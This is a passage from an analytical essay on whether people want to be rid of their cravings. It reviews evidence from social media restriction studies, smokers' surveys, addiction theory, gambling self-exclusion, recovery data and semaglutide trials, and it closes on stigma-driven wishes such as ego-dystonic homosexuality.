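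The question about a world without the platform gave different results from the choices about money. Only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok, though 60% chose a four-week shutdown at their university. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it and 46% chose the shutdown. A month's break on campus is different from permanent abolition, so the answers needn't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say what share of users is trapped. The general pattern is more secure. Asked the same questions about navigation apps, students on average wanted money to accept a shutdown for everyone, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the results for social media.

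### What people think after a restriction

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone users who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half began at once, and the others served as a comparison group before starting their own two weeks.

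Only 266 people set up the block, and only 119 kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Well-being and mental health nevertheless improved on average across the whole group, and 73% of participants reported higher well-being after the block than before. Feeling better doesn't mean they were glad of the block, but their later phone use gives a hint. In the group that began first, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose partway back, to 265, in the two weeks after the block ended. Because 83% of participants were motivated to cut down from the start, and all of them knew what the study was about, the results can't be assumed to hold for contented users.

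Two smaller trials give somewhat more direct evidence of how participants felt about cutting down. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, 25 people (78% of the group with a reminder app) chose to keep using it once they were free to stop. In *Reducing social media use via contingency management*, a trial in which people were paid to cut down, four participants rated the experience, mostly favourably. One had found it difficult at first but "enjoyed being off my social apps" after a few days. Four people are too few to establish much, and participants in both trials had volunteered to use less.

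Knowledge at Wharton's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades* describes an experiment by Alp Sungu and colleagues with nearly 17,000 students at ten colleges and universities in India. For a semester, randomly chosen groups had to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture. Their grades and their fear of missing out both rose slightly. They also became more supportive of restrictions than the control group, and less likely to prefer a classroom without a ban.

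Because the groups were assigned at random, living under the ban must have caused the difference in attitudes. This is the best evidence among these trials that people can come to endorse a restriction they did not choose. But the students were judging a rule that applied to the whole class. A student may approve of the rule because nobody else is distracting her, or because she misses less when all the phones are in the box, and still be happy to want her own phone.

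Surveys of American teenagers are less encouraging. Chalkbeat's *Students are more likely to support this type of school cellphone ban* (2026) reports that 48% considered their school's phone rules too strict and 42% just right. Brookings' *A year later what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* found that the share who thought their school's policy had done harm fell from 24% to 17% over a year, but most of the change was towards neutral views.

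The measured effect of restricting phone use can also depend on how long researchers track it. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied American schools that made students lock their phones in pouches. Students' well-being fell in the first year, and the effect turned positive only in later years.

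## What smokers, drinkers and people in recovery say about their cravings

Surveys asking American smokers whether they want to quit are larger and go back much further than the surveys on social media. But the smokers who answer them today are unlikely to be typical of earlier ones. Fortune (2026) reports that 9% of American adults smoked in 2025, compared with 42% in the mid-1960s.

### Regret at starting and the wish to quit

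In a telephone survey of more than 8,000 smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, about 90% agreed that they would not have started smoking if they had it to do over again. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong and colleagues, 2004) reported this figure, which is the one researchers cite most often. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) found a lower share, 71.5%, expressing this regret among 1,331 American smokers surveyed online in 2014.

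Most of this gap probably comes from the answers on offer. Nayak and colleagues let people say "don't know", and about 21% did. Only about 8% said they would start again. Among those who gave a definite answer, the share with regrets was

71.5 / (71.5 + 8) ≈ 0.90,

which matches the four-country figure. So very few smokers are glad they started, but about a fifth are unsure if a researcher lets them be.

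Regretting having started smoking is different from wanting to lose the craving. Smokers who regret starting wish they had never acquired the habit, which most smokers took up when they were young. In a 2012 Gallup poll, 88% of smokers said they would not start again, but only 78% said they would like to give up (Davis, 2012, *In U.S., Smokers Light Up Less Than Ever*). The poll included only 166 smokers, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a gap in this direction makes sense because giving up takes effort that never starting would not have required.

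Young smokers often regret starting, too. ASH's *Most Young Smokers Wish They Had Never Started* (2026) reports that 69% of smokers aged 11 to 17 in Great Britain would not have started if they could go back, and 64% want to quit.

Questions about quitting at least concern what smokers want now. In a 2022 national survey reported in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 67.7% of American adults who smoked wanted to quit. About 53.3% had tried to in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded, meaning they had quit within the year and stayed off cigarettes for at least six months.

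The breakdown by education suggests that failure to quit is weak evidence that someone is content to smoke. Smokers with a graduate degree were about as likely to want to quit as those who had not finished high school (67.8% and 64.3%), but their success rate was four times as high (16.8% and 4.0%). A difference in the wish to quit is unlikely to explain that gap.

People who want to stop smoking and people who only feel they ought to can also both answer yes to a yes-or-no question about quitting. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between non‐daily smoking and motivation to stop smoking*, separated the two groups in a survey of 13,277 smokers in England. Among daily smokers, 25.4% did not want to stop, and another 18.7% thought they should stop but didn't really want to. The remaining 56% said they wanted to. If everyone in the "should" group had answered yes to a simpler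 question, the figure would have been 75%. The American result lies between these two figures, and some of the people counted in it may have meant that they ought to quit.

The English survey also asked about urges to smoke in the past 24 hours. About 30% of daily smokers described their urges as strong or worse, compared with about 10% of occasional smokers. But occasional smokers were more likely to be highly motivated to stop (21.0%, compared with 14.8% of daily smokers). More than a third of the occasional smokers had felt no urge that day, so they had little craving to be rid of. Asking smokers whether they want to quit is therefore no substitute for asking about their cravings.

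Some smokers may also say no when asked if they want to quit because they set too high a standard for wanting to. Balmford and Borland found that many seem to believe they need a rational, unambivalent desire to quit before it is worth trying. A smoker with mixed feelings might therefore deny wanting to quit while still wishing the craving would go away.

Other people's opinions affect the answers too. Fong and colleagues found more regret among smokers who thought that smoking was not socially acceptable, and among those who worried about their health or felt more addicted. Attitudes have also shifted as smoking has become rarer. *Smokers Increasingly Motivated and Able to Quit as Smoking Prevalence Falls*, a review of the evidence on this, reports that in the Australian state of Victoria the odds that a smoker was happy to smoke for life fell by about 3% a year between 2001 and 2016. One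 might have expected the odds to rise, because the smokers keenest to quit would do so first and leave the more contented ones behind. Perhaps contented smokers gave up as well, or perhaps higher prices and disapproval made them less contented. If the second explanation is right, the surveys partly measure how a society treats smokers.

### Cravings that grow without the pleasure

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have a theory of how a person could come to crave something far more than they enjoy it. They distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure it gives. Wanting in this sense is a reaction, not a considered wish, and the sight of a lighter or the smell of a bar can set it off, sometimes without the person noticing.

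Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more reactive in people who are vulnerable to this change, which can last for years after they stop. In their theory, dopamine drives wanting but not liking, so people come to want the drug more while the pleasure it gives them stays the same or declines.

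The first evidence came from rats. Like human babies, rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, the rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more without seeming to like it more. In a more extreme experiment, researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas, which activates the same wanting system, whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave them painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after a shock or two, but these rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

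Studies of people support the same conclusion. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate the taste of chocolate and milkshakes normally even when they have become apathetic about getting them. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. A patient who had never been interested in gambling may have good reason to regard an urge to gamble as foreign.

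Critics of the theory object that addicted people often go on enjoying their drugs. Robinson and Berridge agree, but argue that the theory requires only that wanting increase more than liking. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who became addicted reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. So only some addicted people get no pleasure from the drug. According to rival theories, people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal or out of habit, and Robinson and Berridge accept that both contribute. They are defending their own theory here, but many experiments support the separation of wanting from liking, and it doesn't depend on all their other claims about addiction.

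The finding is a reason not to infer pleasure from behaviour when studying what people value. It doesn't show a second-order desire, such as a wish to be free of a craving. The rats kept returning to the rod, but nobody supposes they wished they didn't want to. A person can also enjoy every drink and hate the craving, or get little from cigarettes and not mind wanting them. The theory does explain why a craving may outlast a decision to quit, so people who want to be rid of both the habit and the craving can stop smoking years before they stop wanting to.

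### Addiction as a rational choice

Some economists have argued instead that addicts are doing what they think best. In "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that past use builds up an *addiction stock*, which makes the person worse off overall and makes the next dose more valuable.

Suppose that before Ruth started smoking, her well-being on a typical day would have been 10 without a cigarette and 11 with one. After some years of smoking, it is 4 without one and 8 with one. She is worse off either way, but a cigarette now adds 4 instead of 1. A rational addict foresees this, discounts the future consistently (her β is 1), and smokes only if the pleasures outweigh the later losses in well-being.

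The example also shows why widespread regret doesn't easily refute the theory. Ruth at 8 would rather be back at 10, but she may still be right to smoke, because quitting means living at 4 until the addiction stock runs down. She would be delighted if someone could remove the stock overnight. A rational addict can therefore have an unwanted desire without a self-control problem.

Regret is harder to reconcile with a rational decision to *start*. Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos (1995) tried to do so in "Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret", in which people don't know how easily they will become addicted and some find out too late. That would explain some regret, but 90% is a large share to attribute to bad luck. Nayak and colleagues also found that most smokers had begun without much thought, and that these smokers were more likely to regret starting. Young smokers are also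 poor at predicting whether they will quit. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, cite American data in which 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who didn't expect to.

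Gruber and Mullainathan wanted to test the theory against a rival in which smokers have the same addiction stock but also a present bias. Both theories predict that people will smoke less when cigarettes cost more, so we can't tell them apart by smoking rates, but they make different predictions about happiness. If Ruth is a rational addict, a tax can only hurt her, because she would already have cut down if that made her better off. If she has a present bias and knows it, the tax may help her smoke less, as she had been planning to do.

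The test used surveys in the United States and Canada that ask people how happy they are. States and provinces raised their cigarette taxes at different times. Gruber and Mullainathan compared changes in happiness between people who were likely to smoke, judging by their other characteristics, and people in the same place who were unlikely to. In both countries, the likely smokers became happier when taxes rose. The American data covered 36,421 people, and the World Database of Happiness summary, *Study Gruber & Mullainathan (2006)*, reports that fewer of the likely smokers called themselves unhappy and more called themselves "pretty happy", while the share who were "very happy" hardly changed.

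European data contradict this. In *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) applied a similar method to data from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, and found that higher prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives. Smoking bans had almost no effect on people in general. But they made smokers who had recently tried and failed to quit happier, according to IZA's *Smoking bans make (some) smokers happy* (2013), which reports on an earlier version of the study.

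I would be wrong to declare a winner on this evidence.

The studies cover different places and periods, and both relied on guesses about who smoked. The finding about bans is the most useful here because it concerns people whose attempts to quit showed that they wanted to stop, and the bans seem to have helped them.

Even a clear result about taxes would be weak evidence about unwanted desires. Gruber and Mullainathan point out that naive smokers would feel worse off under a tax. They also discuss a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which being tempted is unpleasant in itself. Of these models, it comes closest to describing a wish to lose a craving. It too predicts that taxes make smokers worse off, because a smoker who can still afford cigarettes is as tempted as before and now pays more. So the unhappy European smokers might include many unwilling addicts.

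### Answers given during a craving

How much people value a drug also depends on when they are asked. In "Altered States" (2007), Badger, Bickel and colleagues studied a small group of heroin users who were taking buprenorphine, a medication that relieves craving for opioids. The patients chose between an extra dose of the medication and various sums of money, sometimes just before their regular dose, when they were craving, and sometimes just after it. The extra dose would come either that day or five days later.

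Patients valued the extra dose more when they were craving, even if they would not get it for five days. Their present craving was weak evidence of how they would feel by then, so this looks like a mistake, like that of the employees in Amsterdam who ordered snacks while hungry. But the patients who had just had a dose may also have been wrong, by forgetting how bad the craving would be.

The same problem affects surveys of people's wishes about their cravings. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke and typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over. If a researcher asked one of them mid-flight whether she wanted to be rid of her craving, she might not see why it mattered. A wish that people express both before and after a dose would be much better evidence than one they express only in a clinic, an hour after taking their medication. Badger and colleagues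 asked only about the value of the dose, so their results don't show whether the patients' second-order desires changed along with it.

### Gamblers who ban themselves

Gamblers in many countries can ask to be barred from gambling. In Great Britain, they can use GAMSTOP, a free register that opened in 2018, to block themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They can't cancel the block early. More than half a million people had signed up by 2025. Signing up is a stronger sign of a real wish than accepting a contract from a researcher, since gamblers have to look for the register themselves and nobody pays them to join.

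Many of them then try to gamble anyway. Ladouceur, Jacques and colleagues (2000), in "Analysis of a Casino's Self-Exclusion Program", surveyed 220 people who were banning themselves from a casino in Quebec. Of those who had banned themselves before, 36% had gone back into the casino during the earlier ban, typically about six times. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in "Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion", surveyed online gamblers in Sweden, which has a national self-exclusion register. Of those who had excluded themselves, 38% said they had gambled regardless, often on unlicensed sites.

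Frankfurt's unwilling addict would behave as these gamblers did, signing up for the ban when calm and looking for a way round it when the craving was strong. The Quebec gamblers who came back to ban themselves again are hard to explain otherwise. An algorithm that learned only from the latest choice would classify this behaviour as a change of mind. As with other commitment devices, though, a gambler may sign up only because of debts or an ultimatum from his wife.

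There is some evidence that voluntary casino bans weaken the desire itself. For up to two years, Ladouceur, Sylvain and Gosselin (2007) followed 161 people who had banned themselves from casinos. Their urge to gamble fell and they felt more in control. The study had no comparison group, and people usually sign up when their problems are at their worst, so some of them would probably have improved without a ban.

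### How many people recover

Most people who become dependent on a drug eventually stop being dependent. "Probability and Predictors of Remission from Life-Time Nicotine, Alcohol, Cannabis or Cocaine Dependence" (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) estimated the rates from a survey of about 43,000 American adults.

| Drug | Lifetime chance of remission | Time until half had remitted |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 84% | about 26 years |
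| Alcohol | 91% | about 14 years |
| Cannabis | 97% | about 6 years |
| Cocaine | 99% | about 5 years |

*Remission* here means that someone no longer meets the diagnostic criteria for dependence. They may still use or crave the drug. The rates are somewhat too high, because a household survey leaves out people who have died of their addiction, are in prison or live on the street.

The most famous case of mass recovery is American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed nearly 900 men who had come home in 1971, about a fifth of whom had been addicted to narcotics there. Only 5% of the addicted men became addicted again within their first year back, and 12% within three years. About half of them tried narcotics again at home, so their recovery wasn't simply due to losing access to the drug. One explanation is that they had left behind the places and people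 that triggered their cravings, which fits Robinson and Berridge's finding that such reactions depend heavily on context. The men's desire for heroin had been strong, but for most of them it seems to have depended on being in the war. The relapse figures don't show whether they had wished to be rid of it.

For "Prevalence and Pathways of Recovery" (2017), Kelly, Bergman and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans whether they used to have a problem with drugs or alcohol but no longer did. They report that 9.1% of adults, about 22 million people, said yes. About 46% of these had recovered without treatment, a support group or any other formal help, and fewer than half considered themselves "in recovery".

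### Whether people in recovery can speak for those still using

People in recovery may not be representative of current users, because those who want to lose their cravings may be more likely to recover. Suppose that 100 people are addicted, and that 50 of them want to be rid of the craving while the other 50 don't mind it. If 40 of the first group recover and only 10 of the second, then 80% of the people in recovery will accurately report that they had wanted to lose the craving, but only 20% of those still using (10 out of 50) will want to lose it. Anyone who applied the first figure to current users would be wrong about most of them.

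People who recovered may also have had cravings that were easier to lose. Robinson and Berridge note that many people who misuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, and suggest that many of them never became strongly sensitised. These people may sincerely believe that anyone who wants to stop can.

Memory is another problem. A woman who has been sober for ten years may have a marriage and a job that she would not have had otherwise, and this probably affects how she remembers her drinking. She may recall having always hated it, when at the time she hated it only when she was hungover. Her approval of the change is good evidence of how she sees her life now, but much weaker evidence of what she wanted then.

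Treatment programmes can shape these accounts too. Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to admit that they are powerless over alcohol, and people who have told their story in those terms at hundreds of meetings will probably use the same terms with a researcher. Interviews suggest that people in treatment don't always adopt this vocabulary. For "Strong-Willed But Not Successful", Snoek, Levy and Kennett (2016) interviewed 69 people in treatment. Most described themselves as having strong willpower, and the researchers concluded that recovery depended more on good strategies than on resolve. The large group in Kelly and colleagues' survey who recovered without help offers a better check on the programmes' influence. If they disown their old cravings as often as people who went through treatment, the programmes can't be responsible for it.

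When people are asked also matters. In "Beyond Abstinence" (2018), a further analysis of the same survey, Kelly, Greene and Bergman found that people who had been in recovery longer were generally happier, but happiness and self-esteem were lower towards the end of the first year than at the beginning. A researcher who asked only people at that stage might conclude that many regretted stopping, but waiting until they were ten years into recovery would leave out those who had regretted it enough to start again.

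Some people never wanted to give up the drug entirely. In "Recovery from DSM-IV Alcohol Dependence", Dawson and colleagues (2005) studied 4,422 Americans who had been dependent on alcohol more than a year earlier. A quarter were still dependent. About 18% no longer drank at all, and a similar share drank at low-risk levels without symptoms. These moderate drinkers seldom appear at recovery meetings, and they may well still enjoy wanting a beer at the end of the week. If they once wished to be rid of a desire, it was perhaps the desire for a sixth beer. A system that based its view of what problem drinkers want on abstainers' answers would also remove the desire for the first beer.

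Former users' accounts are even less likely to represent the smokers in England who said that they did not want to stop. Some of these smokers may be resigned after several failed attempts, and others may just like smoking. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same people about their cravings while they are still smoking and again after some have quit, and keep track of those who never quit.

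## Drugs that remove a craving

A drug can weaken a craving within weeks, whereas people in recovery have usually lost theirs over years in which much else in their lives changed. The best-known example is semaglutide, which imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1. Doctors first prescribed it for diabetes, as Ozempic, and later for weight loss, as Wegovy. It slows the emptying of the stomach and acts on parts of the brain involved in appetite. According to the editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, researchers began testing such drugs on drinkers after patients unexpectedly reported less interest in alcohol.

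These drugs allow a test that commitment devices don't. A smoker who locks up her cigarettes still wants them. If a drug took away her craving, researchers could ask her whether she was glad, and ask again once she had stopped taking it and the craving had come back. They can also assign the drug at random, so the people who lose a craving aren't simply the ones who most wanted to lose it.

### Trials with drinkers

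Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 Americans with the disorder, none of whom was seeking treatment, weekly injections of either low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. In a laboratory session where alcohol was available, the people on semaglutide drank less than those on placebo. In daily life they reported weaker cravings and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. HMP Global Learning Network's *Semaglutide Reduces Cravings in Adults with Alcohol Use Disorder* quotes the researchers as saying that people drank less without "volitional attempts to reduce drinking". That suggests the drug reduced how much they wanted to drink, rather than helping them keep a resolution.

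Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, ran a longer trial in Copenhagen with 108 patients who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. For 26 weeks, half received semaglutide, most at the full weight-loss dose, and half received salt water. Patients wore blindfolds and listened to music during the injections so they wouldn't recognise the click of the semaglutide pen. The researchers also offered everyone up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy.

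Their main measure was the share of heavy drinking days, on which a man drank at least 60 grams of pure alcohol or a woman at least 48. At the start, patients had about 17 such days in their heaviest recent 30-day stretch. By week 26 the share had fallen by 41.1 percentage points in the semaglutide group and 26.4 in the placebo group. After adjusting for starting levels, Klausen and colleagues put the difference at 13.7 points, which works out at

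0.137 × 30 ≈ 4 days a month.

A blood marker of alcohol consumption fell in the semaglutide group but on average did not change in the placebo group, even though patients there reported drinking much less. Patients may therefore have exaggerated some of their improvement, but the difference between the groups looks real.

A third trial, *Oral semaglutide for alcohol use disorder* (Schacht, Sakai and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. Fifty overweight or obese people who wanted treatment took semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. In the main test, after six weeks, participants held and smelled their favourite alcoholic drink for three minutes and then rated their craving on a single scale. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (Psychiatric News, *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption*, 2026). But the semaglutide group scored lower on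 a longer craving questionnaire that same week (Hedrih, *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, 2026). They also had weaker cravings in daily life and fewer heavy drinking days, though their average consumption over all days, including days without drinking, did not fall significantly (AJMC, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?*, 2026).

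Schacht and his co-authors question whether a single rating measures craving well. They may be right, but they chose that rating in advance as their main test, and in a trial with many measures, a few will often favour the drug by chance. Their evidence on craving is therefore weaker than the Copenhagen evidence.

The evidence on whether semaglutide reduces smoking is mixed. It did so among the smokers in Hendershot and colleagues' trial, but had no detectable effect on smoking among the 31 smokers in the Copenhagen study.

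### Craving less and drinking less

In both American trials, people on semaglutide drank less on drinking days but did not have fewer drinking days. Perhaps they still wanted to start drinking but lost interest after a few drinks. Drink counts can't confirm this, because people also drink less when alcohol makes them feel ill. In Copenhagen, 57% of the semaglutide group had nausea and 24% developed an aversion to food, compared with 7% and 2% of the placebo group. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation, because it was mostly temporary while the fall in drinking lasted. However, they did not systematically measure how severe these symptoms were. The editorial leaves open whether patients benefit because alcohol is less rewarding, because they lose weight or because the drug puts them off drinking.

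Craving scores are more direct evidence. In the Copenhagen trial, they fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and by 6.1 with the placebo. Patients on the placebo therefore improved about two-thirds as much, perhaps because of the therapy and the weekly visits.

A blood test can check what patients say about their drinking, but nothing comparable exists for craving. Patients who guess which treatment they are getting may report the cravings they expect to have, which is a real problem with a drug as famous as semaglutide. AJMC reports that in the trial of tablets, people on the placebo were more likely to guess their group correctly than people on semaglutide. In the Copenhagen trial, five patients left the placebo group because they had got a prescription for semaglutide elsewhere.

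Those five clearly wanted the drug, but their reason may have been to lose weight. Klausen and colleagues used more than 20 outcome measures, but none measured whether patients were glad to crave alcohol less. Patients on semaglutide rated their psychological health somewhat better than the placebo group did, but they did not rate their overall quality of life better.

### Food noise

Researchers who interview people taking these drugs for their weight have come closer to asking that question. Many of these people say the drug has quietened their *food noise*, meaning persistent thoughts about food. Chong, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, interviewed 31 patients of an obesity clinic in Ireland. Sixteen were still losing weight after an average of five and a half months on medication, and the other 15 had stopped losing weight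 after an average of 17 months.

Many described the quiet as a relief. Some in the first group hardly thought about food at all, and one said they might forget to eat. Other patients had mixed feelings about what they had lost. Some, especially those with nausea, enjoyed food less, and one said toast "tasted like cardboard". But some patients without nausea enjoyed their meals more, because they ate more slowly.

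Du, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy*, argue that patients who say food tastes different may mean that they taste it differently, like it less or feel less drawn to it. The evidence reviewed in the paper points mainly to patients wanting and valuing food less, not to a damaged sense of taste. A patient could be delighted that she no longer thinks about cake all afternoon but sorry that she enjoys it less at a birthday party. If an interviewer asks only whether she is happy with the drug, her answer will combine the two reactions.

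The relief can also fade during treatment. Five of the 15 longer-term patients said their hunger had come back, though weaker than before, and several said cravings or food noise had partly returned. One had gone back to resisting: "I have to remind myself and say, no, no, you don't want it." Chong and colleagues interviewed each patient only once, so their comparison of early and late treatment is between different people and relies on memory.

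For *Patient experiences with liraglutide for obesity and binge eating disorder*, Følling, Reigstad and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight Norwegians who had taken liraglutide, an older drug of the same kind. All eight had a history of eating large amounts while feeling they had lost control. One described the drug's effect as "food peace" and said that a strong craving returned when the treatment ended. Four had stopped taking it, three because of surgery or pregnancy and one because of side effects. Two of those four planned to start again as soon as they could.

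Some of these patients still felt uneasy when they were full, and the unease went away only if they overate. Many had used food since childhood to calm themselves, and losing a craving doesn't give them another way to do that. The researchers wrote to 72 former patients and only eight took part, so the study is very small and may overrepresent people with good experiences.

Even enthusiastic users may be grateful for something other than a quieter appetite. *Beyond the prescription* (Jensen, Gualano and colleagues, 2025) draws on fieldwork in Brazil, Denmark, Japan and the United States. A Danish user was delighted to be free of constant thoughts about food and supposed that this "probably is how ordinary people feel". An American user was pleased that people treated them better after they lost weight, and another credited the drug with giving them the confidence to ask for a pay rise. Some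 people put up with severe vomiting to stay on the drug, and one was living off pension savings to pay for it. These people plainly value the drug, but some may have objected to their appetite only because it made them fat.

### Whether the drugs serve autonomy

The philosophers Ryan and Savulescu (2025) argue in *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy* that semaglutide can make people more autonomous. They compare it with Antabuse, which makes people sick if they drink alcohol, and with stomach surgery, which makes them feel full or ill if they overeat. With such treatments, the desire often survives and can still dominate a person's attention. They argue that semaglutide "frees a person from the problematic desire" and so in a way lets people choose their desires. This makes people more autonomous on theories that understand autonomy as having the desires one wants to have.

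The argument is persuasive for people who want to be rid of a desire, but it doesn't cover everyone whose desire the drug weakens. The participants in Hendershot and colleagues' trial had agreed to take a drug, but they weren't seeking help with their drinking, and some may have been content with it. Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy to have his craving, would not want semaglutide to weaken it.

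Other critics object that Ryan and Savulescu don't ask where the wish comes from. In *Weighty matters*, Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025) call Ryan and Savulescu's conception of autonomy individualistic, because stigma, discrimination and economic inequality shape people's decisions about treatment. In *Reply*, Ryan (2025) accepts as fair the criticism that a broader conception of autonomy was missing, but holds that the two sides largely agree.

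In *Food unease*, Greer (2026) doubts that food noise is a distinct thing that people suffer from. The term has no agreed medical definition that separates it from ordinary hunger. Greer argues that when fat people repeatedly hear that their hunger is a symptom, they may come to experience hunger and eating as unpleasant. Talk about food noise would then help create the wish that the drug satisfies, and could leave even people who never take the drug worse off.

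Refusing the drug may also become harder. In *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality*, Freeman and Emerick predict that doctors will see fat patients who decline it as irrational, and that clinics may increasingly require weight loss before other treatment. If so, researchers can't assume that everyone who takes the drug wants to lose their appetite.

These criticisms show that wanting to lose weight is poor evidence of wanting to lose an appetite, but they don't rule out that some people want the latter. The Norwegian patients said food took up so much of their attention that they lost track of conversations, which is a reason to want to think about food less at any weight. But stigma affected them too, and several said that comments about their bodies made them want to binge. Researchers could separate the two wishes by asking people whether they would still take the drug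 if it reduced their thoughts about food but left their weight unchanged. The trial of tablets would have been a good place to ask a similar question about alcohol, since the two groups' weight changes did not differ significantly.

The philosopher Tooming argues in *The risks of erasing our desire with Ozempic* that a desire is part of how a person sees and cares about the world, so someone who treats it as an illness may lose a valuable part of their experience. He would rather people reshaped their desires through imagination. A reader who takes Ozempic for diabetes replied that his desires were as strong as ever but that he needed less to satisfy them, such as a couple of bites of ice cream. Other patients do report enjoying food less, so his experience doesn't refute Tooming. Whether someone loses anything valuable seems to vary from person to person, and asking them afterwards is the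 obvious way to find out.

### Approval after the change

But the drug may also have changed the standards by which they answer. Suppose that Daniel loves food but is tired of thinking about it. He could take a drug that dulls his appetite or join a cookery club that sharpens it. He scores the two lives out of 10 like this:

| | Enjoyment of food | Peace of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Life on the drug | 2 | 8 |
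| Life in the club | 8 | 2 |

At the moment he gives food and peace of mind equal weight, so both lives score 5 and he has no preference. A year on the drug would make him care less about food, with a weight of 0.2 for food and 0.8 for peace of mind. He would then compare the two lives like this:

drug: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8,

club: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2.

A year in the club would reverse the weights, so he would score the club at 6.8 and the drug at 3.2. Whichever he chose, he would sincerely tell an interviewer that he was glad he had. His approval can't show that he chose well, because he would have approved of the other choice too.

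Most changes don't guarantee approval, so it can still be weak evidence. Say that 90% of the people whom a change suits approve of it afterwards, but so do 60% of the people it doesn't suit. If the chance that it suited someone was 50% to begin with, their approval raises it only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If they disapprove, it drops to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

When a change tends to make people approve of it, their regret is more informative than their praise. For example, a patient who still misses enjoying food after a year on semaglutide tells us more than one who is pleased not to think about food.

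Relying on the person's view before the change wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who has thought about food all day since childhood may not be able to imagine life without those thoughts, and a craving can distort judgement, as it seemed to do in the study of heroin users.

It would help to ask the same person before they take the drug, while it is working, and after they have stopped and the craving has returned, when they can remember being without it.

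| Before | On the drug | After the craving returns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to lose it | Glad | Wants to lose it again | The desire was unwanted |
| Doesn't mind it | Glad | Wants to lose it | The person learned something from being without it |
| Doesn't mind it | Glad | Happy to have it back | The approval depended on the drug |
| Wants to lose it | Misses it | Happy to have it back | The person had underestimated what the desire was worth |

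The two Norwegians who planned to restart liraglutide come closest to fitting the first row. But Følling and colleagues did not interview them before they first took the drug, and the two may have been more worried about their weight than about their cravings.

The Copenhagen researchers collected no information about alcohol after week 26, but they could have gathered better evidence with little extra effort. A doctor telephoned every patient five weeks after the trial to check on their safety, when most of the drug would have left their bodies. The doctor could also have asked whether the craving for alcohol had returned and whether the patient wanted to be rid of it.

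A better trial would also switch some patients to a placebo without telling them when, so that their answers reflected the returning craving rather than the news that treatment had ended. Researchers would need to follow the people who quit the drug early, since those who disliked its effects are the most likely to leave. The researchers should also ask separately about craving, enjoyment and weight. If people wanted to lose the craving before, during and after treatment, the drug could not have created the wish. Other people's contempt might still have created it, because patients live with that contempt throughout.

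## Wishes produced by stigma, illness or too much self-restraint

Other people's contempt can make someone want to lose a desire that would otherwise do them no harm. For much of the twentieth century, many gay men and lesbians wished they were straight, and psychiatrists offered to help them change. The wish was often sincere, and some people held it for decades and went through painful treatments to try to fulfill it. Their attraction to their own sex would look as clearly unwanted as a smoker's craving if we judged only by what they said, what they endured and how long they kept trying.

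### Wishing to be straight

The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders in 1973. The next edition, published in 1980, added a narrower diagnosis, *ego-dystonic homosexuality*, for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to be heterosexual. (A feeling is "ego-dystonic" if the person experiences it as alien or unacceptable.) The diagnosis therefore depended on a second-order desire, since people with the same attraction who had no wish to lose it did not meet the definition.

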